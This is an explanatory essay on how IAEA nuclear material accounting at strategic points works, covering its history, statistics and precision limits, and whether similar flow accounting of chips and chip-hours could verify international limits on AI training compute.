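# Flow accounting at chokepoints as a model for verifying AI compute use

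## The nuclear precedent and the AI question

Flow accounting verifies an agreement by measuring what passes through a few known places instead of searching everywhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used it since the 1970s to check that states do not turn uranium and plutonium from their civil nuclear industries into bombs. Its inspectors track the material using each plant's records, their own measurements, seals and cameras, and on a routine visit they see only part of the plant. Researchers who study how states might agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a similar system for computing power, or compute. Inspectors would count chips, meter the data centres that house them and ask the centres' operators to account for their large computing jobs.

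The nuclear method is appealing for diplomatic as well as technical reasons. It took its present form because states with advanced industries did not want foreign inspectors walking freely through their plants, and AI developers have comparable secrets to protect.

### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It counts five states as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joins promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offers these states help with civil nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

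A promise alone would have given little assurance, because civil and military programmes use much the same materials and plants. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, with more work, bomb material. A reactor produces plutonium as it burns uranium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Article III of the treaty therefore requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the measures the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

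Before the treaty, the IAEA inspected plants on a much smaller scale. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* explains that the earlier agreements covered only specified items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. The treaty extended inspection to all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. By 2020, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Introduction of Comprehensive IAEA Safeguards (INFCIRC/153)*, the IAEA had agreements in force with 183 countries and some 221,000 "significant quantities" of material under safeguards, each roughly enough for one bomb.

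The new duty was a nuisance for a country with a small research reactor. West Germany, Japan and Italy hoped to sell reactors and fuel services abroad, so for them it meant opening an entire industry to inspection while their American, British and French competitors had no such obligation. The IAEA's founding statute made the prospect worse because it gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data".

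### West Germany's complaint

Early in 1967, as the United States and the Soviet Union neared agreement on a joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germans argued furiously in public about it. Hughes (1967), who headed the US State Department's intelligence bureau, surveyed the objections for the Secretary of State in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Several of the objections concerned industry. Erik Blumenfeld and Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, both members of parliament from the governing Christian Democratic parties, and a number of scientists feared that IAEA inspectors from Communist countries would use their visits to steal nuclear technology. Their colleague Werner Marx worried that the Soviet Union could hobble West German research by alleging that civilian projects were a cover for weapons work. The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, visited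 Washington on 8 and 9 February, and a chronology published by the National Security Archive lists industrial espionage among the subjects he discussed with the US secretaries of state and defence.

West Germany had real commercial interests at stake. Its engineers were developing fast breeder reactors, which would use plutonium by the tonne, and nobody had yet worked out how to safeguard such quantities. Küntzel's *Bonn und die Bombe*, a history of West German nuclear policy, describes the expectation that inspectors would interrupt production and add to its cost. Bonn also wanted the nuclear powers to share the burden of inspection, and in December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to inspectors. The offer did little to even out the burden. By 1985, Küntzel notes, the IAEA was inspecting four of about 250 civil nuclear plants in the United States.

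Western officials answered the charge of espionage by pointing out that a state could refuse any individual inspector and that inspection procedures did not allow spying. They also suggested that inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear body, might carry out the inspections for a transitional period.

It is hard to say how far the West Germans believed their own complaint about espionage. Hughes judged that their deepest objections were political and military, because the treaty would leave them permanently second-class beside Britain and France and end any chance of a European nuclear force. Küntzel is more suspicious. He cites a confidential 1967 study, from a research institute that advised the government, which found that IAEA inspections had so far satisfied everyone involved. A second study from the same institute could not establish that stricter inspections would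 hinder civil work. So espionage was at least in part a respectable argument for people with other reasons to dislike the treaty. The complaint still shaped the agreement, because the United States wanted West Germany to join and West Germany would not accept inspectors having access to all places at all times.

### The Karlsruhe answer

The alternative came from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where the physicist Wolf Häfele led the work on fast breeders. On 17 February 1967, Häfele attended a meeting of ministry officials and scientists in Bonn, where the government's disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, summed up the negotiating position. Ideally, the treaty would have no article on inspection. Failing that, Bonn wanted as few human inspectors as possible and automatic instruments at the important points in the fuel cycle, described in the minutes as "black boxes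 on the chimney". Küntzel compares the ideal inspector to the man who reads the gas meter without entering the flat. He also credits Häfele with the term "strategic points", based on the account of an American official who took part in the later negotiations.

*Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant* (Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues, including Häfele, 1970) shows most clearly what this meant inside a real plant. The Karlsruhe centre carried out the study under contract to the IAEA. It examined the small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, designed to handle 200 kilograms of uranium oxide a day, and identified three places where an inspector would have to stand.

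One area was the hall where spent fuel arrives. The plutonium there is still inside solid fuel assemblies, so the inspector can check the seal on the transport cask, then count and identify the assemblies. Another was the area at the far end of the plant where the operator bottles, stores and ships the products and the waste. The area between them was harder to inspect. It was a row of concrete cells where machines chop up the fuel, acid dissolves it and a series of chemical steps separates uranium from plutonium. Hagen and colleagues proposed an inspection room outside this process area to receive instrument readings, and a place in the plant's laboratory where inspectors could collect samples.

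The instruments were meant to block particular ways of cheating. A sensor on the crane would record each load of fuel going into the first cell, and radiation monitors on the cell's outer surfaces would show whether any came out by another route. A neutron device would measure how much fissile material remained in the discarded metal tubes. The most important measurement was taken at the tank holding the freshly dissolved fuel, because it establishes how much plutonium enters the chemical process. If an operator drew off some of the solution while the tank was filling, the level would still rise and the level recorder would show nothing odd, so the design called for liquid detectors on the pipes connected to the tank. An operator might also substitute a sample from a tank with weaker solution, so the design called for comparing detectors at both ends of the sampling line.

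The inspector would not see the extraction and purification steps, which Hagen and colleagues listed as unimportant for safeguards and where a competitor might have had most to learn. The chemistry in these steps can stay private if the inspector knows what went in and what came out, and can tell that nothing left by another route. Hagen and colleagues put the cost of the system at about 3 per cent of the cost of reprocessing, much of it for chemical analyses.

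The design, including its inspection room, still existed only on paper. The larger hope of replacing people with instruments failed. By Küntzel's account, years of research at Karlsruhe never produced devices that could do the job alone, and inspectors proved indispensable in plants that handle uranium and plutonium. The restriction on where inspectors go was the part of the idea that lasted.

### From the preamble to the model agreement

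West German diplomats spent 1967 working the idea into the treaty. An American draft of 3 April already limited inspection to nuclear material and no longer covered the plants. The principle appears in the final text's preamble, where the parties express support for research into safeguarding the flow of material by "use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". A preamble creates no duties, and this one endorsed research more than a finished method.

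West Germany then used its signature as leverage. According to the National Security Archive, Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty, and West Germany signed only in November 1969, soon after Brandt succeeded him. When it signed, the government declared that it would ratify only if safeguards were limited to nuclear material and applied at strategic points. Japan would not ratify until West Germany did.

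A committee of the IAEA's board wrote the detailed rules. It began work in June 1970, with delegations from more than 40 states, and met 82 times. Bytchkov and Carlson describe its two competing aims as keeping the IAEA's verification independent and making the treaty easier to accept by simplifying inspection. The committee produced the template for every later agreement under the treaty, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 6 instructs the IAEA to apply the preamble's principle as far as technology permits.

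Paragraph 116 defines a strategic point as a location, chosen when the IAEA examines the design of the plant, which together with all the other strategic points yields "the information necessary and sufficient for the implementation of safeguards measures". The word "necessary" limits inspectors to what they need, and "sufficient" means that the chosen points, taken together, will be enough. But the definition holds only "under normal conditions", which allows for cases in which they are not enough.

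The access rules follow from this definition. Until the IAEA and the state agree on the list of strategic points, inspectors may visit any location where the state's first report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. After that, paragraph 76(c) gives routine inspectors access only to the strategic points and to the accounting and operating records. If the IAEA considers the resulting information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection of other places or information, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. In an urgent case, the IAEA's board can call for immediate action.

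Other clauses address the espionage complaint more directly. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some design documents especially sensitive, inspectors can study them on the state's premises without taking copies to Vienna. A state can also request a special "material balance area" around a commercially sensitive step. This is a bounded part of a plant for which inspectors can establish what enters, what leaves and what is present, so they can check the totals without looking inside. The IAEA template also limits inspection time, with routine inspections of reactors and sealed stores capped at one sixth of a man-year (50 working days) per facility.

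The state keeps the accounts, and the IAEA checks them against its own measurements. For each area, it reports the "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded amount and the amount physically present. American arms control experts complained in 1970 that the inspector had become little more than an auditor. The complaint had merit, because an auditor works from declared records, and Iraq's hidden weapons programme, discovered in 1991, was not in them.

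### Chips, operations and models

In the proposals for AI, compute takes the place of nuclear material. It has its own vocabulary, which is simpler than the nuclear one.

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 (released in 2022), is a processor built to do very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in running a neural network. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that supplies such chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. The largest hold many tens of thousands of chips, with fast links that allow thousands to work on a single job.

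An operation, often written FLOP for "floating-point operation", is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers give the size of a training job as its total number of operations. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. The H100's theoretical peak is about 10<sup>15</sup>, or a million billion, operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.

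A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so ten chips working for six hours make 60 chip-hours. It resembles the hours on a taxi driver's timesheet, which show how long the car was out but not how far it went. For the distance one also needs the utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves on a given job. Utilisation is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The quantities fit together as follows:

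operations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour. A job of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 58 days on 50,000 chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, the same job on the same chips takes 77 days. An inspector who knows the chip-hours but has to guess the utilisation will therefore be unsure how much work the chips did.

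Training produces an AI model. A program feeds the model large amounts of text or other data, compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts it slightly, over and over. In later stages the model often generates its own attempts at a task, and a score for each attempt guides the adjustment. Inference means using a model to produce answers, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer, without changing the model. Training and inference can run on the same chips.

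Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them or more. They contain what the model has learned, and anyone with access to the files can copy them. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again. The weights are therefore among the most valuable things a spy could take from a developer, along with the code and methods behind the training.

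### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the nuclear method to AI rests on five premises.

1. *Compute is necessary for dangerous AI.* Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without a certain amount of uranium or plutonium of the right kind. In the same way, nobody can create or run AI systems of the sort an agreement would restrict without a large amount of compute.
2. *Inspectors can measure compute.* They can count chips as a stock and record chip-hours or operations as a flow, accurately enough that a serious violation would stand out from ordinary error.
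3. *Inspectors can tell its uses apart.* With measurements and the operator's own declarations, they can distinguish a permitted job, such as answering customers' questions, from a forbidden one, such as training a model above an agreed size.
4. *Inspectors can find hidden stocks.* If a state or company keeps chips off the books, someone will discover them before they have done enough work to matter.
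5. *All this needs less access than reading code.* Inspectors can do their work at a few agreed places and from agreed records, without open-ended entry to a developer's offices, software and weights.

If all five hold, a state could prove that it was keeping to a limit on AI without exposing its developers' secrets. It would do this by declaring its chips, accepting meters at its data centres and accounting for its training runs.

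## How a nuclear material balance works and how precise it is

Nuclear accounting relies on the conservation of matter. Plutonium that enters a room either stays there or leaves, so an inspector can calculate how much should be there now from the starting amount, what came in and what went out. The arithmetic is simple, but measuring accurately is hard, and at the largest plants ordinary measurement error could hide enough plutonium for several bombs.

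### One accounting period

Before accounting begins, the IAEA studies the plant's design and divides it into material balance areas. It draws each boundary where the operator can measure everything that crosses it. *Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (IAEA, 1985) describes a typical reprocessing plant with three areas: fuel receipt, chemical separation and product storage. These roughly match the areas in the Karlsruhe study.

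The accounts use measurements from "key measurement points", the strategic points where the material is in a measurable form. At a reprocessing plant, the two most important are the accountability tanks at either end of the chemical process. Staff calibrate these tanks so that the liquid level gives the volume, and analyse a sample to find how much plutonium each litre contains.

An accounting period begins with a physical inventory, in which the operator measures all the nuclear material in the area and inspectors verify the result. From then on the operator keeps a book inventory, adding each receipt and subtracting each shipment. The operator of a reactor also calculates and enters the plutonium it produces and the uranium it uses up, and the operator of any plant subtracts material that is measured and discarded as waste. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the state reports these changes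 within 30 days of the end of each month.

To close the period, the operator takes another physical inventory. At a fuel factory this means halting production for a few days, cleaning out the process lines, measuring the scrap, and tagging and listing every container. The operator can then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

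Suppose a workshop starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. The books show 60 kg. If the staff find 58.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg. The MUF can also be negative, because measurement errors sometimes lead the staff to find more than the books show.

A positive MUF may have an innocent cause, such as powder stuck inside equipment, solution collected at the bottom of tanks, or small unmeasured losses. It may also mean that someone has taken material. Under the model agreement, the IAEA states the MUF for each area together with its limits of accuracy, since the figure means little without them.

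### Checking the operator's figures

An operator who removes material can try to hide it by keeping accurate records and hoping that the loss will pass for measurement error, a method the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls "diversion into MUF". The operator can also falsify the records, for instance by overstating a shipment, so that they balance perfectly. Because a perfect balance doesn't rule out diversion if all the figures come from the operator, inspectors also take their own measurements.

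Inspectors first compare the plant's accounts with its operating records and the state's reports. For example, the amount of plutonium recorded in the accounts should be consistent with the reactor's power output. Inspectors then count the items, read the serial numbers and test a random sample with radiation detectors, which can reveal a dummy item without anyone opening it. To find smaller discrepancies, they weigh containers and take samples for chemical analysis.

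Random sampling works well when a cheat has to tamper with many items. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium. To remove 8 kg, the operator has to empty ten cans. If inspectors test 20 cans at random, and the test always detects an empty one, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. If a single can held the whole 8 kg, they would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it with the same sample, and would have to test 90 cans to raise that to 90 per cent.

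Measuring is slow, so inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid repeating it. If they seal a can after measuring it and the seal is intact at the next visit, they need not measure the can again. A seal on a reactor vessel shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. A camera above a spent-fuel pond records when the heavy casks that carry the fuel arrive and leave. During a stocktake, seals also prevent the operator from presenting the same can twice. Fuel borrowed from another plant is harder to spot, so inspectors may visit both plants at the same time.

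Even if a seal was broken by accident or a camera failed because the lights went out, inspectors no longer know that the material is where they left it, so they have to measure it again. For this reason, the model agreement treats accounting as the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as complements.

### How much and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss to look for. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich the material. These figures allow for losses during manufacture.

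Some experts think these values are too high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. He cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a one-kiloton bomb needs 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium if its builders have little technical skill and 1 kg if they are highly skilled. By those estimates, an inspector who could reliably detect a loss of 8 kg might still miss the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs.

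Inspectors also need to discover a loss before the material has been made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components. Its goals for how quickly to detect a loss, which Cochran quotes from the IAEA glossary in use at the time, roughly follow these conversion times.

| Material | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
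|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For separated plutonium, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish its weapon components before inspectors were due to notice. Cochran adds that even a month would leave too little time for diplomats to intervene. The IAEA's 1985 booklet describes these numbers as the product of technical and political judgement, and inspectors use them to plan how often to visit.

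The goals cover two patterns of theft. In an abrupt diversion, someone takes a significant quantity at one time. In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the accounting period.

### Countable items and bulk material

Nuclear accounting works best at an ordinary power reactor. The fuel arrives in large assemblies with engraved serial numbers. Every 12 to 18 months the operator shuts the reactor down, moves a fifth to a third of the assemblies to the spent fuel pond and loads fresh ones. Inspectors can count every assembly, so they need no statistical test to detect a missing one. If the assemblies remain intact, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero.

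Counting spent fuel assemblies does not establish how much plutonium they contain. The operator calculates that from the reactor's history, and nobody measures it until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel. After that, there are no items to count. The plutonium flows in solution through tanks and pipes behind thick shielding, and its concentration changes along the way, so inspectors have to infer its quantity from volumes and samples. The records of such a "bulk" plant never match its physical inventory exactly, even if everyone is honest.

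### Error and false alarms

Even if nobody takes anything from a bulk plant, its MUF will vary around zero from one period to the next. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures this spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the results fall within one σ of zero.

The inspectors have to choose a level of MUF at which to raise an alarm. A low level would bring accusations against honest operators, while a high one would let real losses pass. In 1985 the IAEA planned for a false alarm probability below 5 per cent and a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent. An alarm level of 1.65σ produces false alarms 5 per cent of the time. But a true loss of exactly 1.65σ would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. To raise the chance of detection to 95 per cent, the loss has to be larger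 by another 1.65σ:

smallest loss detectable with 95 per cent probability ≈ 3.3σ

Stealing a smaller amount still risks detection. A loss of one σ triggers the alarm about 26 per cent of the time, which might deter a cautious government but gives its neighbours little assurance.

Taking more measurements reduces the effect of random errors but not of biases. A plant might measure 8,000 kg of plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, with an error of 1 per cent, or 0.2 kg, on each. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is uncertain by only about 4 kg. If the tank's calibration makes every reading 1 per cent too high, the total is wrong by 80 kg. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, listed biases of this kind above 1 per cent in measurements of solutions, ten times the target.

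### A plant that treats 800 tonnes a year

A large commercial reprocessing plant treats about 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the fuel contains 1 per cent plutonium, 8 tonnes of plutonium pass through the plant. An overall measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss would have to reach about 264 kg before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it from the annual balance. The theft of one significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

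The Office of Technology Assessment made the same calculation with 0.8 per cent plutonium in the fuel, and also for smaller plants. The table gives its figures for a 1 per cent error and the detectable loss for each plant size.

| Spent fuel per year | Plutonium in the fuel | One σ | Loss detectable with 95% probability | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes | 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |
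| 100 tonnes | 800 kg | 8 kg | 26 kg | 3 |
| 800 tonnes | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg | 26 |

The quality of measurement is the same in every row, but the absolute error grows with the amount of plutonium passing through the plant. The amount needed for a bomb stays at 8 kg, so an accounting method that works at a pilot plant can fail at a commercial one. The same would be true of any fixed limit on a growing flow, possibly including a limit on computing power. Better instruments help, but even with an error of 0.2 per cent, the detectable loss at the largest plant is still about 42 kg, or five significant quantities.

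For a time, the IAEA adjusted its goal to fit what accounting could achieve. Until the mid-1980s it aimed to detect the loss of either 8 kg or 3.3 per cent of a reprocessing plant's annual plutonium, whichever was larger. An 800-tonne plant could meet that standard while losing enough plutonium for two dozen bombs. The IAEA argued that inspections designed to find a larger loss still have some chance of finding a smaller one. They do, but at a plant of this size the chance is hardly better than that of a false alarm. The IAEA dropped the percentage from its criteria in 1991.

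Limits on inspection time add to the difficulty. For plants that handle plutonium, the model agreement caps routine inspection at 30√*E* man-days a year, where *E* is the annual throughput or the stock in kilograms, whichever is larger. The cap is never lower than 450 man-days. An 800-tonne plant has eight times the measurement error of a 100-tonne plant but is allowed less than three times the inspection time, about 2,400 man-days a year compared with about 850.

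Cochran estimates that the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants is 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput, and concludes that a state with a large plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without being detected.

### Near-real-time accounting

Defenders of the system reply that a balance can be drawn up more than once a year. In near-real-time accounting, the operator and inspectors estimate the plant's contents every day or week while it runs. Instruments measure the solution in the tanks, and computer models estimate the plutonium in equipment that instruments cannot reach, perhaps a tenth of the total in process. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a shorter period, so the error in kilograms is smaller. At the 800-tonne plant, 1 per cent of a month's plutonium is 5.3 kg, compared with 64 kg for a year's.

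This helps greatly against abrupt diversion but less against a patient thief, who could take 700 grams a month and have a significant quantity within a year, without any one month's figure looking odd. Inspectors therefore examine the whole series of results, using statistical tests to look for a steady drift in the running total. Random errors make that total wander at a limited rate, while a steady loss pulls it consistently in one direction.

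The tests need a baseline from a period when nobody is stealing material. An operator who planned ahead could spoil the baseline by secretly adding and removing material at random, so that the plant's measurements looked noisier than they were. The IAEA intended to guard against this by comparing plants, but few large plants existed and most had unique designs.

The Office of Technology Assessment collected several estimates of the method's precision. A 1985 study from Karlsruhe put the detection limit at about 17 kg for an abrupt diversion and 24 kg for a protracted one. A 1984 study gave uncertainties of 15 to 30 kg. Some specialists hoped to detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg even at an 800-tonne plant. At THORP, a large British reprocessing plant, the designers aimed for a σ of 6.7 kg on the annual balance, which implies a detectable loss of about 22 kg, or nearly three significant quantities.

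These figures date from 1984 to 1995, and those for THORP were design targets, not results. Taken at face value, they are roughly a tenfold improvement on the simple annual balance, but most of the estimates are still above one significant quantity.

### Containment and process monitoring

A thief has to remove the plutonium from the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. Soon after the fuel dissolves, 8 kg of plutonium is spread through about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive acid. Stealing it there would require extra pipes, a shielded place to put the liquid and a similar amount of weaker solution to replace it. Theft becomes easier later in the process, and once the plant has concentrated the product, the same 8 kg fits into 30 to 40 litres.

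Inspectors therefore study the plant's drawings and check its pipes during construction, before radiation makes the cells inaccessible. But more than 1,000 pipes and other lines pass through the shielding of a large plant, and IAEA experts conceded that they could never completely rule out a hidden feature. The 1985 booklet called it nearly impossible to be sure that no bypass existed, and concluded that inspectors had to keep checking the material balance across the process area.

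Process monitoring is a further safeguard. Instruments track each transfer of liquid between vessels, so inspectors can check whether the plant is running as the operator has declared. If one tank falls by 500 litres and the next rises by 480, inspectors can ask about the difference that day.

The added confidence requires giving up some privacy. At a large plant, measurements at either end of the process are not precise enough on their own, so inspectors also need a stream of data from inside, and the separation steps cannot stay as private as the Karlsruhe design intended. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that real-time monitoring would be more intrusive. It would also require many inspectors. The office expected THORP and Rokkasho, a plant then under construction in northern Japan, to need about 45 each, when the IAEA had only about 200 inspectors and assistants worldwide.

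Experts disagreed about whether all this was enough. IAEA officials maintained that they could safeguard large plants. John Googin, a senior scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, thought that even well-meaning operators would not always know where significant amounts of plutonium were, and would miss small continuing thefts by people who knew the plant. The Office of Technology Assessment took a middle position, finding that the whole system was stronger than measurement precision alone suggested, but that nobody could say by how much. That seems right, but it is awkward for a method whose appeal was that it produced numbers. Anyone can calculate the detection probability that accounting provides, whereas confidence in seals, cameras and design checks rests on judgement, even though they may well make theft much harder.

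Rokkasho was meant to test the newer methods at full scale in a country without nuclear weapons. It was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year. By May 2026 its owner had postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and the local governor expected the plant to miss its latest deadline of March 2027. The owner plans to reprocess 70 tonnes in the second half of the 2027 financial year and to reach 400 tonnes a year, containing 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Even at half the designed output, a 1 per cent error in measuring a year's plutonium would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities.

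## Whether computing power can be accounted for like fissile material

Plutonium is hard to measure in a large plant, but inspectors know why they are measuring it, and 8 kg is as dangerous today as in 1970. Compute accounting can work the same way only if inspectors can measure compute and it is as necessary to powerful AI as plutonium or enriched uranium is to a bomb.

Compute can mean either a stock or a flow. The stock is the chips themselves, and a data centre's count stays the same unless someone moves them. The flow is the work those chips do over time, measured in chip-hours or operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, that inspectors can verify some agreements from the stock alone. To verify a cap on the compute a state may own, they need the state's declarations and some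 assurance that it has no undeclared chips, but they don't need to know what the chips are doing. To verify a limit on training runs, they also need to measure the flow, because a state can use the same chips within the limit one week and beyond it the next.

### Why count compute at all

The belief that compute is necessary rests largely on observed regularities called scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that as developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the compute, the model's error in predicting its training data falls predictably, following a power law. Roughly, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same proportion, so further improvement takes more and more compute.

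Developers also need data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and often water. Baker and colleagues compare these on two properties that affect how intrusive inspections must be. Inspectors need not look into unrelated business if a resource has few uses outside large-scale AI, and a resource that takes up a lot of space is harder to hide.

| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
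|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Algorithms are about as specialised as chips, but they fit on a memory stick. Electricity needs power stations and substations that are easy to see, but it also has many other uses. Water is the weakest candidate. Evaporative cooling uses about 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, but a data centre can avoid this by using chillers, which need more electricity.

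In a brief, the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute is quantifiable and that only a few companies have enough of it for the most advanced work (United Nations, 2025). These are good reasons to prefer compute to the alternatives. Comparing compute with plutonium makes it easier to judge whether it is good enough to support an agreement.

### Chips and plutonium compared

| Property | Plutonium | AI compute |
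|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 kg of metal fills less than half a litre | The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, with power and cooling |
| Specialisation | Reactor fuel and bombs, with few other uses | Mostly AI, but the chips can also run other heavy calculations |
| Producers | Reactors and reprocessing plants in a limited number of states | A handful of chip designers and manufacturers |
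| Conservation | Material that enters a plant stays there or leaves | Chips stay or leave, but the work they do vanishes from the stock |
| Durability | Half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | A chip has a useful life of some years |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible for chips, trivial for the models they produce |

Large clusters of AI chips are harder to hide than plutonium. A thief could carry enough plutonium for a bomb out of a building in a bag, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips needs its own building and several megawatts of electricity. Chips that inspectors miss also matter less each year as newer ones outperform them, whereas plutonium that a state concealed decades ago can still go into a bomb.

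Specialisation is less clear-cut, because the chips that train AI models can also simulate weather or molecules, and a developer could describe a forbidden training run as a simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest moving simulations to ordinary processors, devising a separate check for each kind of job, or classifying jobs from their code and the way data moves between chips. Each option somewhat reduces the operator's efficiency or privacy.

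In principle, inspectors can count chips exactly, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor. Operations are more like plutonium in solution, whose quantity inspectors have to infer. Chip-hours fall in between, since one chip can provide at most 24 of them a day.

### Work that leaves no gap in the stock

Material balance accounting can detect diverted plutonium because less plutonium remains afterward. A chip used for a month on a forbidden training run is still in its rack at the end, with the same serial number, so the opening and closing inventories match. If inspectors apply the nuclear formula to chips alone, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero whether or not the operator has cheated.

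Inspectors therefore have to account for time. Over a 30-day month, 50,000 chips supply 36 million chip-hours, and every one of them is either used or lost. This gives inspectors a firm upper limit on use, and a violator cannot save idle hours to use in a later month. But while inspectors can reweigh plutonium after a seal breaks at a nuclear store, they cannot go back and measure chip-hours after a meter fails at a data centre, and only other records can show how the operator used them.

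The products of computing time can be stored, however. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), considers a rule that would make companies devote all their compute to serving customers for a time, and warns that they might generate training data beforehand for later use. A developer could also generate training data before any limit took effect, and an opening inventory of chips would not show that data.

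Model weights are the most important of these stored products. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a drive of that size. Copying the file does not change the chip count at either end. A state needs another 8 kg of plutonium to build a second bomb, but a developer can copy a trained model as many times as it likes. It still needs chips to run the copies.

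Compute accounting can help show that a developer did not train a forbidden model, but it cannot show that the developer does not possess one. Late detection is also a more serious problem than it is with fissile material. Inspectors who recover stolen plutonium have largely undone the theft, but nobody can be sure that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted.

### Looking for a significant quantity of compute

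Nuclear inspectors know how large a loss to look for because the IAEA has defined a significant quantity for each material. Critics' figure for plutonium differs from the IAEA's by a factor of about eight, but both are estimates of the amount needed for a bomb, which physics keeps within a narrow range.

Governments have tried to draw a comparable line for AI. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US export rule, issued and withdrawn in 2025, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. European legislators and the US Commerce Department chose these numbers to pick out the most advanced models of the time, and no known danger begins at either one.

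The larger number is still useful for showing how much hardware a threshold represents. 100,000 chips, each with an H100's peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chips | At 30% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 386 days | 289 days | 231 days |
| 25,000 | 154 days | 116 days | 93 days |
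| 100,000 | 39 days | 29 days | 23 days |

Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly achieve about 50 per cent in training, so the right-hand column is a reasonable assumption for a skilled violator.

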